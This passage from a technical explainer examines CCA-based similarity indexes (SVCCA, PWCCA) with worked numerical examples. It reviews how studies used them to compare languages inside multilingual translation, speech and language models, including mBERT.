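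Whitening removes this dependence on scale. It transforms a matrix so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two neurons correlate. The whitened version of X is X C_X^(−1/2), where C_X^(−1/2) is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix. For a diagonal matrix, this is one divided by each standard deviation (the square root of the variance), so here it is diag(0.5, 1). Y is already white. The cross-covariance of the whitened matrices is

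T = C_X^(−1/2) C_XY C_Y^(−1/2)

which in the example gives

T = diag(0.5, 1) × diag(1.6, 0.3) × diag(1, 1) = diag(0.8, 0.3)

After whitening, any weighted sum whose squared weights add up to 1 has a variance of 1, so its covariance with another such sum is also their correlation. To find the most correlated pair of sums, we therefore need the unit vectors u and v that maximise uᵀTv, which SVD provides. The singular values of T are the canonical correlations, here 0.8 and 0.3. The largest is the highest correlation any pair of weighted sums can reach. Each later one is the highest that remains among sums uncorrelated with those already found. There are as many canonical correlations as neurons in the smaller matrix, and they all lie between 0 and 1.

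The singular vectors give the weights. For the top pair, u is (1, 0), and multiplying it by C_X^(−1/2) gives a = (0.5, 0), a weight of 0.5 on neuron 1 and 0 on neuron 2. The weighted sum Xa is a canonical variable, with one value per sentence.

In this example each neuron of X already corresponds to one neuron of Y, so CCA doesn't need to combine neurons. Suppose instead that Y's two neurons are replaced by the mixtures (y₁ + y₂)/√2 and (y₁ − y₂)/√2. The correlation between the first neurons of X and Y falls from 0.8 to 0.57, and between the second neurons from 0.3 to −0.21. The canonical correlations are still 0.8 and 0.3, because the weights in b can undo the mixing.

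### Which part of the SVD CCA uses

The SVD of an activation matrix, X = USVᵀ, shows what whitening discards. Substituting it into the formula for whitening gives

X C_X^(−1/2) = √(n − 1) UVᵀ

The canonical correlations are the singular values of U_XᵀU_Y, where U_X and U_Y are the U matrices of the two languages. This product includes neither the singular values in S nor the directions in V. Without S, a direction that carried 80% of the variance counts the same as one that carried 0.1%.

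The singular values of U_XᵀU_Y are also the cosines of the principal angles between the column spaces of U_X and U_Y, a geometric reading that *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) sets out. In the example, the angles are about 37° and 73°. The principal angles in the previous section compared the V matrices of two languages instead. Unlike V, U has one row per sentence, so shuffling the sentences of one language would destroy the match.

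### The mean and the mean square

A model with 768 neurons gives 768 canonical correlations for each pair of languages at each layer, and researchers usually want one number. They most often take the mean, which in the example is (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55. The alternative is the mean of the squares, (0.64 + 0.09)/2 = 0.365.

The mean square is the share of the variance in one whitened matrix that a linear regression on the other can explain. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) derive this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Here, Y explains 64% of the variance in the first whitened neuron of X and 9% in the second, or 36.5% on average. The mean can't be interpreted this way, but Kudugunta and colleagues used it as the summary for their translation model.

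Squaring shrinks small correlations by a larger factor than large ones. A layer with canonical correlations of 1 and 0.1 has a mean of 0.55, the same as the example, but a mean square of 0.505. Two studies that use different summaries can therefore rank the same language pairs differently.

### SVCCA

In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) compared layers of separately trained networks and argued that many of a layer's low-variance directions are mostly noise. Whitening gives these directions the same variance as the layer's main direction. For example, it multiplies the values of a direction with a variance of 0.0001 by 100. Suppose two layers have 200 directions each, of which 50 carry an identical signal and 150 carry faint, unrelated noise. Ignoring chance correlations, 50 of the canonical correlations are 1 and the rest are 0, so the mean is only 0.25.

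SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) removes the weak directions first:

1. Centre X and Y.
2. Compute the SVD of each matrix and keep the smallest number of directions that together explain 99% of its variance.
3. Apply CCA to the sentences' coordinates along the retained directions.
4. Average the canonical correlations. There are as many as there are directions in the smaller retained set.

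With the 99% rule, the example does not change. The first direction of X explains only 4/5 = 80% of the variance, so the researcher keeps both directions, and the score is 0.55. With an 80% threshold, the researcher keeps only the first direction of X but both directions of Y, because each direction of Y explains just 50%. The cross-covariance matrix shrinks to a single row, (1.6, 0), and whitening X turns this into (0.8, 0). The only singular value is 0.8, so the SVCCA score rises to 0.8.

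The result depends on how a researcher computes the threshold. The main text of the SVCCA paper refers to 99% of the variance, which is computed from squared singular values, but the formula in its appendix sums the singular values without squaring them. In the example, the singular values of X are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the first direction accounts for only 67% of the unsquared sum. An 80% threshold would then keep both directions and give 0.55 instead of 0.8. The unsquared rule never keeps fewer directions than the squared one, and it can keep many more in a layer with many weak directions.

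The number of retained directions is also worth reporting alongside the score. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer A with 50 directions and two larger layers, B and C, that each contain those 50 directions plus 150 others. The extra directions are noise in B but useful information in C. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, and Raghu and colleagues argue that SVD solves this problem by showing how many directions matter. However, SVCCA averages the correlations over the smaller set of directions, so the score is 1 in both cases. Only the number of retained directions differs, at roughly 50 for B and 200 for C.

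The SVCCA paper tested the method on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Projecting the activations of one 512-neuron layer onto the top 25 SVCCA directions, without retraining, left the network almost as accurate as before. Matching that accuracy with randomly chosen neurons took far more than 25 of them. This is good evidence that most directions were unnecessary for that task. But choosing among ten classes needs few dimensions. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so a multilingual model may well use more of its weak directions.

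### PWCCA

With a threshold, each direction counts either fully or not at all. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, replaced the threshold with a weighted average. Their method, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), keeps every canonical correlation but gives more weight to those whose canonical variables account for more of the original activations.

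Let hᵢ be the i-th canonical variable of X, scaled so that its squared values add up to 1, and let xⱼ be the column of X for neuron j. The inner product ⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩ is the sum, over sentences, of the products of their values. The weight and the score are

αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|

PWCCA = Σᵢ αᵢρᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

where ρᵢ is the i-th canonical correlation.

In the example, h₁ is neuron 1 of X rescaled to length 1. Its inner product with neuron 1 is that neuron's length, √(4(n − 1)) = 2√(n − 1), and its inner product with neuron 2 is zero because the two neurons do not correlate. In the same way, α₂ is √(n − 1). The weights are in the ratio 2 to 1, so

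PWCCA = (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.63

The weights come from X alone, so the score depends on which language is X. Both neurons of Y have a variance of 1, so weights from Y would be equal and the score would be 0.55. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge this asymmetry in a footnote. It is easy to overlook in a table of language pairs, where swapping English and German may change the score. Kornblith and colleagues dealt with the asymmetry by adding the two scores, which is equivalent to averaging them. The average here is 0.59.

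They also show that PWCCA is close to ordinary linear regression. If the formula used squared inner products and squared correlations, it would give the share of the variance in X that a regression on Y explains. In the example, this share is (4 × 0.64 + 1 × 0.09)/5 = 0.53. The regression score weights the directions by variance (4 to 1), while PWCCA weights them roughly by standard deviation (2 to 1).

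The case for PWCCA rests partly on how networks change during training. Morcos and colleagues compared layers during training with the same layers at the end, in image classifiers and small language models. Many canonical correlations were still changing long after the networks' performance had levelled off. The 100 directions that had settled most by the middle of training remained stable, while the 100 that had settled least soon lost any resemblance to their earlier state. They concluded that the unstable directions were probably noise. The experiment directly shows only that these directions kept changing, and some could still matter for rare inputs that barely affect average performance.

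They also built an artificial test with a known answer, using two matrices of 200 neurons and 2,000 examples each. They varied the number of dimensions carrying a shared signal from 20 to 199, rotated that signal in one matrix, and filled the remaining dimensions with weaker, independent noise. As the proportion of signal dimensions fell, the unweighted mean of the canonical correlations also fell, even though the signal still matched perfectly. PWCCA stayed largely stable, and SVCCA came between the two. The test favours PWCCA because the noise was weaker than the signal. If the shared signal were in the weak directions, PWCCA would give it little weight.

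They also considered using Bartlett's test (1941) to estimate how many canonical correlations are statistically significant and averaging only those, but decided against it because the test takes too long to compute.

### How far apart the scores can be

The differences are just as large on real networks. Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is the code that accompanies both papers. Its tutorial, *Introduction*, compares two networks trained separately to recognise handwritten digits, using a layer of 500 neurons and 10,000 images. As a baseline, the tutorial runs the same calculations on two matrices of random numbers.

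| Summary | Two trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 500 canonical correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 directions | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

So the same two layers score from 0.41 to 0.96. The mean of the 20 highest correlations is high partly because it selects the best results after computing them all, which is also why it reaches 0.41 on random numbers. SVCCA selects its 20 directions by variance before computing any correlation, and its score on random numbers is close to zero. The tutorial describes both SVCCA and PWCCA as heuristics that may not suit every network.

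### From comparing networks to comparing languages

SVCCA and PWCCA were designed to compare networks, or training stages of one network, on the same inputs. Raghu and colleagues used SVCCA to show that layers near the input reach their final state earlier in training than layers near the output. Morcos and colleagues trained groups of image classifiers on correct or randomly shuffled labels. In the later layers, networks trained on correct labels resembled one another much more than networks that had memorised shuffled labels did. In all these comparisons, both sides processed the same image or text, so any difference in their activations came from the networks.

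The multilingual use reverses this arrangement by comparing activations from the same network on different inputs. Kudugunta and colleagues noted in 2019 that all the earlier work they knew of had applied SVCCA to activations from the same data. They used translated sentences instead, reasoning that a sentence and its translation have the same meaning, and kept the 99% rule. A score below 1 can now reflect a loose translation, different tokenization or the effect of pooling, as well as differences in how the model treats the two languages.

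The change also affects which transformations an index should disregard.

### Invariances

Kornblith and colleagues list the transformations that leave each index unchanged. An invertible linear transformation multiplies X by a square matrix A that another matrix can undo. It can rescale neurons separately, mix them or rotate the whole space.

| Change to the activations | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
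| Any invertible linear transformation | No effect | No effect if the retained subspace stays the same | Can change the score |
| Rotation or reflection | No effect | No effect | Can change the score |
| Multiplying all neurons by one positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Because all three methods start by centring, adding a constant to a neuron has no effect on them either.

CCA is invariant because whitening removes the scaling and mixing that A introduced. If neuron 2 of X becomes ten times larger, its variance rises to 100 and its covariance with Y rises to 3. Whitening divides by the new standard deviation of 10, so the canonical correlation is still 3/10 = 0.3.

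The effect of the same change on SVCCA depends on the variance threshold. Neuron 2 now accounts for 100/104 = 96% of the variance in X. Under the 99% rule, the researcher still keeps both directions and the score stays at 0.55. With an 80% threshold, the researcher now keeps neuron 2 and drops neuron 1, so the score falls from 0.8 to 0.3. This example fits the classification in a survey of such measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023). *Similarity of Neural Network Models* lists SVCCA as not invariant to linear transformations in general.

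PWCCA changes because its weights depend on scale. They are now in the ratio 2 to 10, which gives (2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3)/12 ≈ 0.38. PWCCA is also sensitive to rotation, because the weight formula uses absolute values. If the inner products of a canonical variable with two neurons are 5 and 0, its weight is 5. Rotating the neurons could turn these into 3 and 4, a vector of the same length, but the weight would then be 7. A rotation can therefore change some weights more than others, although it changes neither the distances between sentences nor the canonical correlations. PWCCA changes only if the transformation affects the language that supplies the weights, so any invertible linear transformation of Y would leave the score at 0.63.

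Of the four claims in the first section, a perfect CCA score establishes linear readout but nothing stronger. The activations of the imaginary languages A, B, C and D are all invertible linear transformations of one another, so both canonical correlations are 1 for every pair, even for A and B, whose neurons have swapped roles, and A and C, whose distances differ.

### Whether the invariance is desirable

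The argument for invariance starts from the fact that the next layer multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W. If the activations change from X to XA and the weights change from W to A⁻¹W, the product stays the same, because XAA⁻¹W = XW. For instance, a neuron with a value of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5 contributes 10 to the next layer, as does a neuron with a value of 20 and a weight of 0.5. Two networks that differ only in this way compute the same function, and Raghu and colleagues argue that an index should treat them as identical.

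Kornblith and colleagues object that rescaling the activations changes what a network learns in a limited time, because gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most. They also found that networks with different random starting weights develop similar high-variance directions, which suggests that scale carries information. An index that ignores scale gives the same score to layers that match only in their highest-variance directions and layers that match only in their lowest-variance directions.

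Suppose the covariances between X and Y in the example were 0.6 and 0.8 instead of 1.6 and 0.3. The canonical correlations would still be 0.8 and 0.3, but the higher one would now belong to neuron 2, which has only a fifth of the variance in X.

| Example | Mean CCA | SVCCA, 80% threshold | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neuron 2 of X multiplied by 10 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
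| Higher correlation on neuron 2 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.47 |

Kornblith and colleagues tested the indexes on ten copies of an image classifier, each trained from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they checked whether the index rated the corresponding layer in another copy as the most similar. Mean CCA found the matching layer 1.4% of the time, SVCCA 9.9% and PWCCA 11.1%, no better than guessing among the roughly ten layers. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), an index sensitive to scale, found it 99.3% of the time.

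This result against CCA did not hold for transformers, the kind of network that matters here. On encoders trained to translate English into German, mean CCA found the corresponding layer 85% to 95% of the time, depending on where in the layer the activations were recorded. The ranges were 76% to 90% for SVCCA and 87% to 96% for PWCCA. However, CCA missed a consistent difference in scale between two kinds of sublayer in these networks.

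A separate objection is that the argument for invariance lets each network have its own weights, whereas a multilingual model applies the same weights W to both languages. If the English activations are X and the French activations are XA, the next layer computes XW for English and XAW for French, and no single change to W can correct the French result without changing the English one. Del and Fishel (2022), in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*, make this point about zero-shot transfer, where a classifier keeps its English weights when it processes French. They conclude that CCA is good for comparing different networks but poor for explaining transfer within one.

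The objection is strong for a linear classifier but weaker for the model's own later layers, which are nonlinear and can also detect the language of the sentence from the activations. These layers could in principle process French and English differently and arrive at the same result. A high CCA score would then reflect something the model uses, even though the two languages do not share coordinates. CCA cannot distinguish this case from one in which the model never uses the match.

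### What the methods assume

All three methods assume that each row of X and the same row of Y come from translations of the same sentence. If a fifth of the sentences in Y had random partners, the covariances between X and Y would shrink by about a fifth, and the canonical correlations would fall from 0.8 and 0.3 to about 0.64 and 0.24. The output would not show that poor alignment was the cause, so the model can appear to handle a language differently when the translations are just noisier.

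They also assume the relation between the languages is linear. Suppose a neuron in X has the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on five sentences, and a neuron in Y has the squares of these values, 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4. The value in X determines the value in Y, yet their correlation is zero. A low score therefore rules out a strong linear relation but not a nonlinear one.

CCA needs many more examples than dimensions. *Introduction* recommends five to ten times as many examples as neurons, which for the 768 neurons of mBERT means about 3,800 to 7,700 sentences. With fewer, CCA can find weights that fit coincidences in the sample, and once the dimensions outnumber the examples, the score doesn't measure similarity at all, as a later section explains. SVCCA needs fewer examples because it reduces the number of dimensions before the CCA step. When some neurons are nearly copies of others, the inverse square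 root of the covariance matrix becomes unstable. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal before inverting it, as Google's code does.

Finally, the plain mean and SVCCA treat every retained direction as equally important. Correlations of 0.8 and 0.3 have the same mean as 0.55 and 0.55, even though the languages share one direction closely and the other hardly at all in the first case, and share both moderately in the second. PWCCA instead treats directions as important in proportion to how much of the activations they account for. Plotting all the canonical correlations in descending order, next to the variance that each canonical variable explains, avoids having to choose between the two weightings.

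## What SVCCA found in multilingual translation and language models

In 2019, Kudugunta and colleagues used SVCCA to compare 103 languages in one translation model. They found that related languages had similar activations, that similarity changed from layer to layer, and that changes in similarity correlated with changes in translation quality. Later studies looked for the same patterns in speech models and large causal language models, with mixed results.

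### A translation model covering 103 languages

The model had 375 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and translated 102 languages into and out of English. It was trained on more than 25 billion sentence pairs from the web, with from about ten thousand to about a billion for each language pair. All the languages shared the same parameters and a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens. A marker at the start of each source sentence indicated the target language.

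Kudugunta and colleagues applied SVCCA to the mean-pooled activations of nearly 3,000 parallel sentences, keeping 99% of the variance. They then drew maps that place pairs of languages with high SVCCA scores close together.

When the model translated into English, the source languages clustered largely by family in the encoder. South Slavic languages also grouped together within Slavic, and Turkish and Azeri were separate from Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Kazakh within Turkic.

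The most striking case is Serbian and Croatian, which many linguists regard as varieties of one language. The Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian text in Latin script, so they had no subwords in common. The two languages were still each other's nearest neighbours at the embedding layer, where the model looks up a fixed vector for each token. At the top of the encoder, they almost coincided on the map.

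Script had more influence at the embedding layer than at the top of the encoder, as the three nearest neighbours of four languages show.

| Language | Embedding layer | Top of the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Yiddish | Lao, German, Thai | German, Norwegian, Danish |
| Urdu | Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto | Hindi, Punjabi, Bengali |
| Basque | Indonesian, Javanese, Portuguese | Portuguese, Spanish, Galician |
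| Spanish | Catalan, Galician, Portuguese | Catalan, Portuguese, Galician |

Yiddish is a Germanic language written in Hebrew script, and by the top of the encoder its three nearest neighbours were all Germanic. Hindi, the closest relative of Urdu, moved from fourth to first among Urdu's nearest neighbours. The neighbours of Spanish, which had far more training data, hardly changed.

### What the clusters support

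Languages from one family often share a script, come from the same region and have similar amounts of text on the web. Kudugunta and colleagues note that languages in one political bloc, for example, may share both a script and the topics people write about. They say such confounds make rigorous comparison extremely difficult.

A few languages help separate these factors. Shared spelling cannot explain the match between Serbian and Croatian, though similar training text could. Basque has no known relatives, so family cannot explain its neighbours, and Kudugunta and colleagues suggest borrowed words or regional influence. Sinhala, an Indo-Aryan language of Sri Lanka, clustered with its relatives at the embedding layer. At the top of the encoder, it clustered with the Dravidian languages, and its nearest neighbour was Tamil. The cause could be a thousand years of contact between Sinhala and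 Tamil, or web pages in both languages about the same local politics. The test sentences had the same content in every language, so differences in topic could only have come from the training data.

SVCCA can also give related languages a high score without the model having learned that they are related. Suppose Serbian and Croatian sentences match word for word, and the model assigns unrelated vectors to the words:

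| | Serbian vector | Croatian vector |
|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Word 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 3) |

A sentence with word 1 twice and word 2 once has a mean-pooled activation of (2/3, 1/3) in Serbian and (5/3, 5/3) in Croatian. Multiplying the Serbian activation by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) gives the Croatian one. The same matrix converts the activation of every sentence made of these words, so the SVCCA score is 1. A real vocabulary has far more words than a layer has neurons, so the match is imperfect. Languages with similar words and word order would still tend to score higher than distant ones.

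The clusters are therefore good evidence that SVCCA scores follow linguistic similarity in a broad sense, but weaker evidence that the model learned this similarity in training. Running the same calculation on a network with random weights would show how much of the pattern comes from the sentences alone.

### How similarity changes between layers

When the model translated into English, the scores between source languages rose from the embedding layer to the top of the encoder. They stayed well below a perfect match, and Kudugunta and colleagues took this as a sign that the languages' subspaces only partly overlap. A study of mBERT with PWCCA, discussed in the next section, reported the opposite trend.

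When the model translated an English sentence into different languages, the input differed only in the marker for the target language. The English activations still diverged through successive encoder layers, depending on the target. Differences in translation or tokenization cannot explain this divergence, so the comparison avoids most of the problems with parallel text. The divergence is evidence against a strict interlingua, in which the encoder would represent an English sentence the same way whatever the target language.

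Because the English tokens line up exactly, Kudugunta and colleagues were also able to run SVCCA with one row per token instead of one per sentence. The trends were similar in the lower layers, but the divergence at the top of the encoder disappeared. They suspect that this is an artefact of the token method. But the usual objection to that method, that tokens in different languages do not correspond, does not apply here, so the divergence could equally be an artefact of mean pooling.

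In the decoder, the activations for English also diverged depending on the source language. Kudugunta and colleagues conclude that the change from source to target may be gradual, with no sharp boundary between encoder and decoder.

### Fine-tuning and translation quality

Kudugunta and colleagues then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a narrower set of data. They made 12 versions, each trained for 40,000 steps to translate one language into English. For each language, they used SVCCA in a way close to its original purpose, comparing the encoder's activations before and after fine-tuning, and then compared the score with the relative change in BLEU.

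Languages whose activations changed most also tended to lose the most translation quality. The paper describes the correlation as strong but shows it as a pair of heat maps, without a coefficient. Activations for Chinese, German, Russian and Italian, which all had plenty of training data, changed little whichever language the model was fine-tuned on. Activations also changed less when the model was fine-tuned on a related language. For instance, fine-tuning on Turkish or Kyrgyz left the other Turkic languages largely intact. Nyanja, a Bantu language with little data, was an exception because fine-tuning on it harmed all the other languages by roughly the same amount.

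Fine-tuning changed activations mostly in the later layers. At the embedding layer, the correlation between a language's activations before and after fine-tuning stayed above 0.98.

SVCCA largely ignores rotation and rescaling, so a fall in the score suggests that the encoder's activations changed by more than that. The fall does not show that this change caused the loss in BLEU, because fine-tuning also altered the decoder, and a large change to the weights could lower both scores independently.

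*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) objects that studies of this kind do not quantify the effects for each language and mostly examine activations in isolation, with little attention to their role in transfer. The fine-tuning experiment partly answers the second objection because it includes translation quality, but it measures how much a model forgets about other languages, not how much one language gains from another.

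### Reading comprehension and speech

Hsu, Liu and Lee (2019), in *Zero-shot Reading Comprehension by Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, studied transfer more directly by training mBERT to find answers to questions within a passage, then testing it in another language. On Chinese questions, mBERT's F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 78.8 after training on English and 88.7 after training on Chinese.

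They also computed SVCCA between mBERT's activations for translated versions of the same data and plotted the scores against performance for each language pair. They reported no correlation coefficient and concluded only that a linear map can relate the activations of different languages to some extent.

If a poor linear match limited transfer, improving the match should help. Hsu and colleagues tried three methods that fit a linear map between the two languages, and an adversarial method that trains the model to make the languages hard to tell apart. None improved the results. On Chinese, the best version reached an F1 of 76.1 and the worst 24.8. These methods may have aligned the languages badly, so the experiment does not rule out a benefit from better alignment.

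In *Towards a Deep Understanding of Multilingual End-to-End Speech Translation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) studied a model that translates recorded speech into text and covers 22 languages. They also averaged the activations over each sentence and kept 99% of the variance. The mean SVCCA score between source languages fell from 0.89 in the first encoder layer to 0.86 in the last, whereas it had risen in the text model, possibly because the lowest layers of a speech encoder respond to acoustic features that all languages share, while a text encoder starts from separate vocabularies. By the last layer, Romance languages scored higher with one another than with other languages, and so did Germanic languages.

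Higher similarity did not always mean better translation. Persian had low similarity scores with the other Indo-European languages, and the multilingual model translated it poorly despite 49 hours of training audio. But languages with very little audio tended to have high similarity scores with most others, and the model translated them poorly too. For Swedish, with two hours of audio, it reached a BLEU score of only 1.1 into English, compared with 3.2 for a model trained on that pair alone.

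Sun and colleagues used linear discriminant analysis to look for language-specific regions. Languages with more data occupied distinct regions, while those with little data shared one. Sun and colleagues argue that a model needs language-specific structure to translate well, and that two hours of audio is not enough to develop it. If they are right, a high similarity score can mean that the model fails to distinguish two languages properly.

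The scores may also reflect differences in the sentences compared. The team searched automatically for matching sentences for each pair of languages, so each pair's score comes from a different set of sentences. They also accepted looser matches than usual, which they acknowledge could pair sentences with different meanings. Chance correlations are larger in small samples, so if the search found fewer sentences for languages with little audio, those languages could score higher for that reason alone.

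### SVCCA on other kinds of data

Some papers use SVCCA without comparing the activations of parallel sentences. In *Bridging Linguistic Typology and Multilingual Machine Translation with Multi-View Language Representations*, Oncevay, Haddow and Birch (2020) used it to combine two descriptions of each language, to try to produce better language vectors. One description was a list of grammatical features from a linguistic database, such as whether adjectives come before nouns. The other was a vector that a translation model had learned for the language as a whole. Each row of their matrices represented a language. They state that they do not use SVCCA to inspect a neural network.

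With vectors learned from 53 languages, the combination predicted the grammatical features of a language left out of training with 85% accuracy, compared with 78% for the learned vectors alone. This shows that the two descriptions complement each other, but not how a model processes sentences in those languages.

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) applies SVCCA to attention scores, which measure how much weight a model gives to different parts of its input. Each matrix has a row for each of 24 layers and a column for each of three parts of a sentence. The SVCCA similarity between the English and Chinese matrices was 0.73. This compares how attention changes through the layers in the two languages and doesn't measure how similar their activations are.

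### Large causal models

In a 2024 bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Analyzing Multilingual Representations in Large Language Models*, Zuo repeated much of the earlier analysis on two causal models of about 7 billion parameters each, LLaMA-2, trained mostly on English text, and BLOOM, trained on text in 46 languages. Zuo ran 1,012 parallel sentences in 15 languages through both models and reduced each activation matrix from 4,096 neurons to 780 directions.

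The average score was generally highest in the middle layers and fell towards the output, starting at layer 24 in LLaMA-2 and layer 16 in BLOOM. This rise and fall makes sense in a causal model, since its last layers have to predict tokens in a particular language. The table gives scores for layer 16 of LLaMA-2.

| Comparison | SVCCA score |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 82.0% |
| Six high-resource languages with one another | 87.8% |
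| High-resource with low-resource languages | 84.5% |
| Five low-resource languages with one another | 84.5% |
| English and German | 88.5% |
| Russian and Bulgarian | 87.7% |
| Belarusian with Russian or Bulgarian | about 84.8% |

High-resource languages are those with a lot of text available for training. Here the amount of text mattered more than language family. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, but its score with Russian was close to the average for unrelated low-resource languages. Occitan, a low-resource language, was an exception. It scored above 86% with all six high-resource languages, perhaps because 38% of its tokens also occurred in the Catalan text.

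Little of the scale is informative, because the random score is already 82%. After centring, 1,012 sentences span at most 1,011 dimensions, so two sets of 780 directions must overlap in at least 780 + 780 − 1,011 = 549 dimensions. At least 549 of the 780 canonical correlations therefore equal 1 whatever the data, and the lowest possible score is 70%. The average for high-resource languages is only about a third of the way from the random score to 100%, and the average for low-resource languages is about a seventh of the way. The order of the scores may still be informative, but a score of 84.5% does not mean that two languages share most of their structure.

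Comparing the two models gives better evidence about the effect of training data than comparing languages within one model. BLOOM's training data included Arabic but not German, Russian or Bulgarian, while LLaMA-2's included those three but not Arabic. Zuo found that Arabic was more similar to several high-resource languages in BLOOM than in LLaMA-2, while German, Russian and Bulgarian were less similar. A language's family and script don't change between models, so they cannot explain these differences. Tokenization could, because LLaMA-2 split the Arabic text into 107,276 tokens, almost one per character, and BLOOM split it into 31,481.

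Similarity also correlated with translation quality. When the prompt included four example translations, the correlation between a language's SVCCA score with English and its BLEU score was between 0.92 and 0.94, depending on the model and the translation direction. The large amount of English training data might have produced this result, so Zuo also tested ten pairs without English. The correlations were 0.81 for LLaMA-2 and 0.73 for BLOOM. Languages with more training data probably have both higher similarity and better translations, and these tests did not control for this.

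Language family is still a factor in more recent work. *Similarity All The Way Up* (2026) compares languages using three distance measures and finds that XLM-R separates the Germanic, Romance and Indo-Aryan languages well. Slavic languages in Cyrillic script formed a different cluster from those in Latin script, whereas the 2019 translation model did not separate Serbian and Croatian in this way. The paper concludes that script influences the overall structure but does not determine it.

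*From Neurons to Semantics* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares more causal models. It tests several similarity indexes on seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, checking how well each language's similarity score predicts its performance. SVCCA's scores had an average correlation of 0.92 with performance on three multilingual benchmarks and 0.84 with performance on two tests of transfer between languages. For CKA, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.68. The paper's own index, based on which neurons are active, had the highest correlations, 0.95 and 0.86. The transfer figures may contain an error, because for three of the indexes, including SVCCA, the paper lists the same Llama 3.1 correlation on both tests.

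Huang and colleagues used only 100 sentence pairs, which is very few for SVCCA. A centred matrix with 100 rows has at most 99 directions. If the SVD step kept 80 of them for each language, at least 61 of the 80 canonical correlations would be 1 whatever the activations were. The score could then depend more on how many directions the SVD step keeps for each language than on whether translations match. The score might still predict benchmark results, since a model may spread its activations differently for languages it handles badly, but that would not be evidence of shared content.

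Leino and Tiedemann reported the most carefully controlled result, which they obtained by applying PWCCA to their four English–Finnish models. They used 20,000 sentence pairs for 2,048 neurons, or almost ten examples per neuron. They also computed scores for shuffled pairs, which no longer match in meaning, and for an untrained model.

In all four trained models, the score rose slowly at first, then quickly in the early middle layers, and stayed near 0.7 until layer 22 of 24. It was far above both controls. The untrained model's result matters most because it shows that the similarity of the sentences themselves cannot produce the high scores. The 2019 clusters were not checked against an untrained model, although this check covers only one pair of languages.

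After layer 22, the cosine similarity between translations dropped sharply, while PWCCA fell only slightly. This may be because the last layers separate English and Finnish mainly by shifting or linearly transforming their activations, which changes the angle between vectors but hardly affects a CCA score.

Generalised CCA extends the method from two languages to many by looking for one set of variables that correlates well with the activations of every language. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images. They used 4,146 examples in 11 languages, centred the activations for each language and kept at most 64 directions before fitting the shared variables.

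They used these variables to edit the models' activations as the models described images. The edit weakened the part of each activation outside the shared subspace, but kept the language's mean and partly protected directions that responded to the image. In one model, this reduced the share of mentioned objects that were not in the picture by 13.8%, from 4.5% to 3.9%, averaged over ten languages. The improvement suggests that the shared subspace contains information the model needs, but the edit also relied on protecting the visual directions, so the result does not test generalised CCA alone.

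## Choosing an index and a pooling method: the dispute over multilingual BERT

In the 2019 translation model, the similarity between source languages rose towards the top of the encoder. In the same year, Singh and colleagues reported that similarity in mBERT fell with depth, but in 2021 another team reported that it rose through the lower layers. Both teams compared translations within mBERT, but they used different indexes and pooling methods.

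### Opposite curves from one model

Singh and colleagues used XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Each example has two sentences, which mBERT reads together after a single CLS token. They recorded the CLS activation for 15,000 examples in each language and computed PWCCA at every layer. Similarity to English was highest near the input, fell steadily with depth, then jumped at the last layer. Fine-tuning mBERT on XNLI did not remove the decline.

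They attributed the jump to the output classifier, which chooses one of three answers. That could explain the jump in the fine-tuned model, but it also appeared before fine-tuning, when mBERT had no such classifier. mBERT was originally trained in part to predict whether one sentence followed another, and this two-way choice may have had a similar effect.

They concluded that mBERT has no interlingua and divides its space by language, more sharply in the deeper layers. As evidence, they cited the family trees they had built from the scores. Trees from layers 6 to 12 grouped Turkish, Azerbaijani, Kazakh and Uzbek together, while trees from lower layers often left out Kazakh, which uses the Cyrillic script. But a tree depends only on which languages are relatively close, so it can look the same whether the scores are all high or all low. PWCCA also centres each language first, so it cannot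 detect whether two languages occupy separate regions. A falling score shows only that the linear relation between translations is weakening.

In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) mean-pooled the activations for 1,000 sentence pairs and measured their similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA), defined below. Between English and Russian, similarity rose to about 0.78 at layer 5 and then declined. The curve had much the same shape before and after fine-tuning, and for the other languages they tested. In their account, the lower layers of mBERT align the languages and the upper layers make predictions for the task. They noted that their results conflicted with those of Singh and colleagues and that XNLI is a more abstract task than theirs, but they did not resolve the conflict.

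### Re-initialising layers

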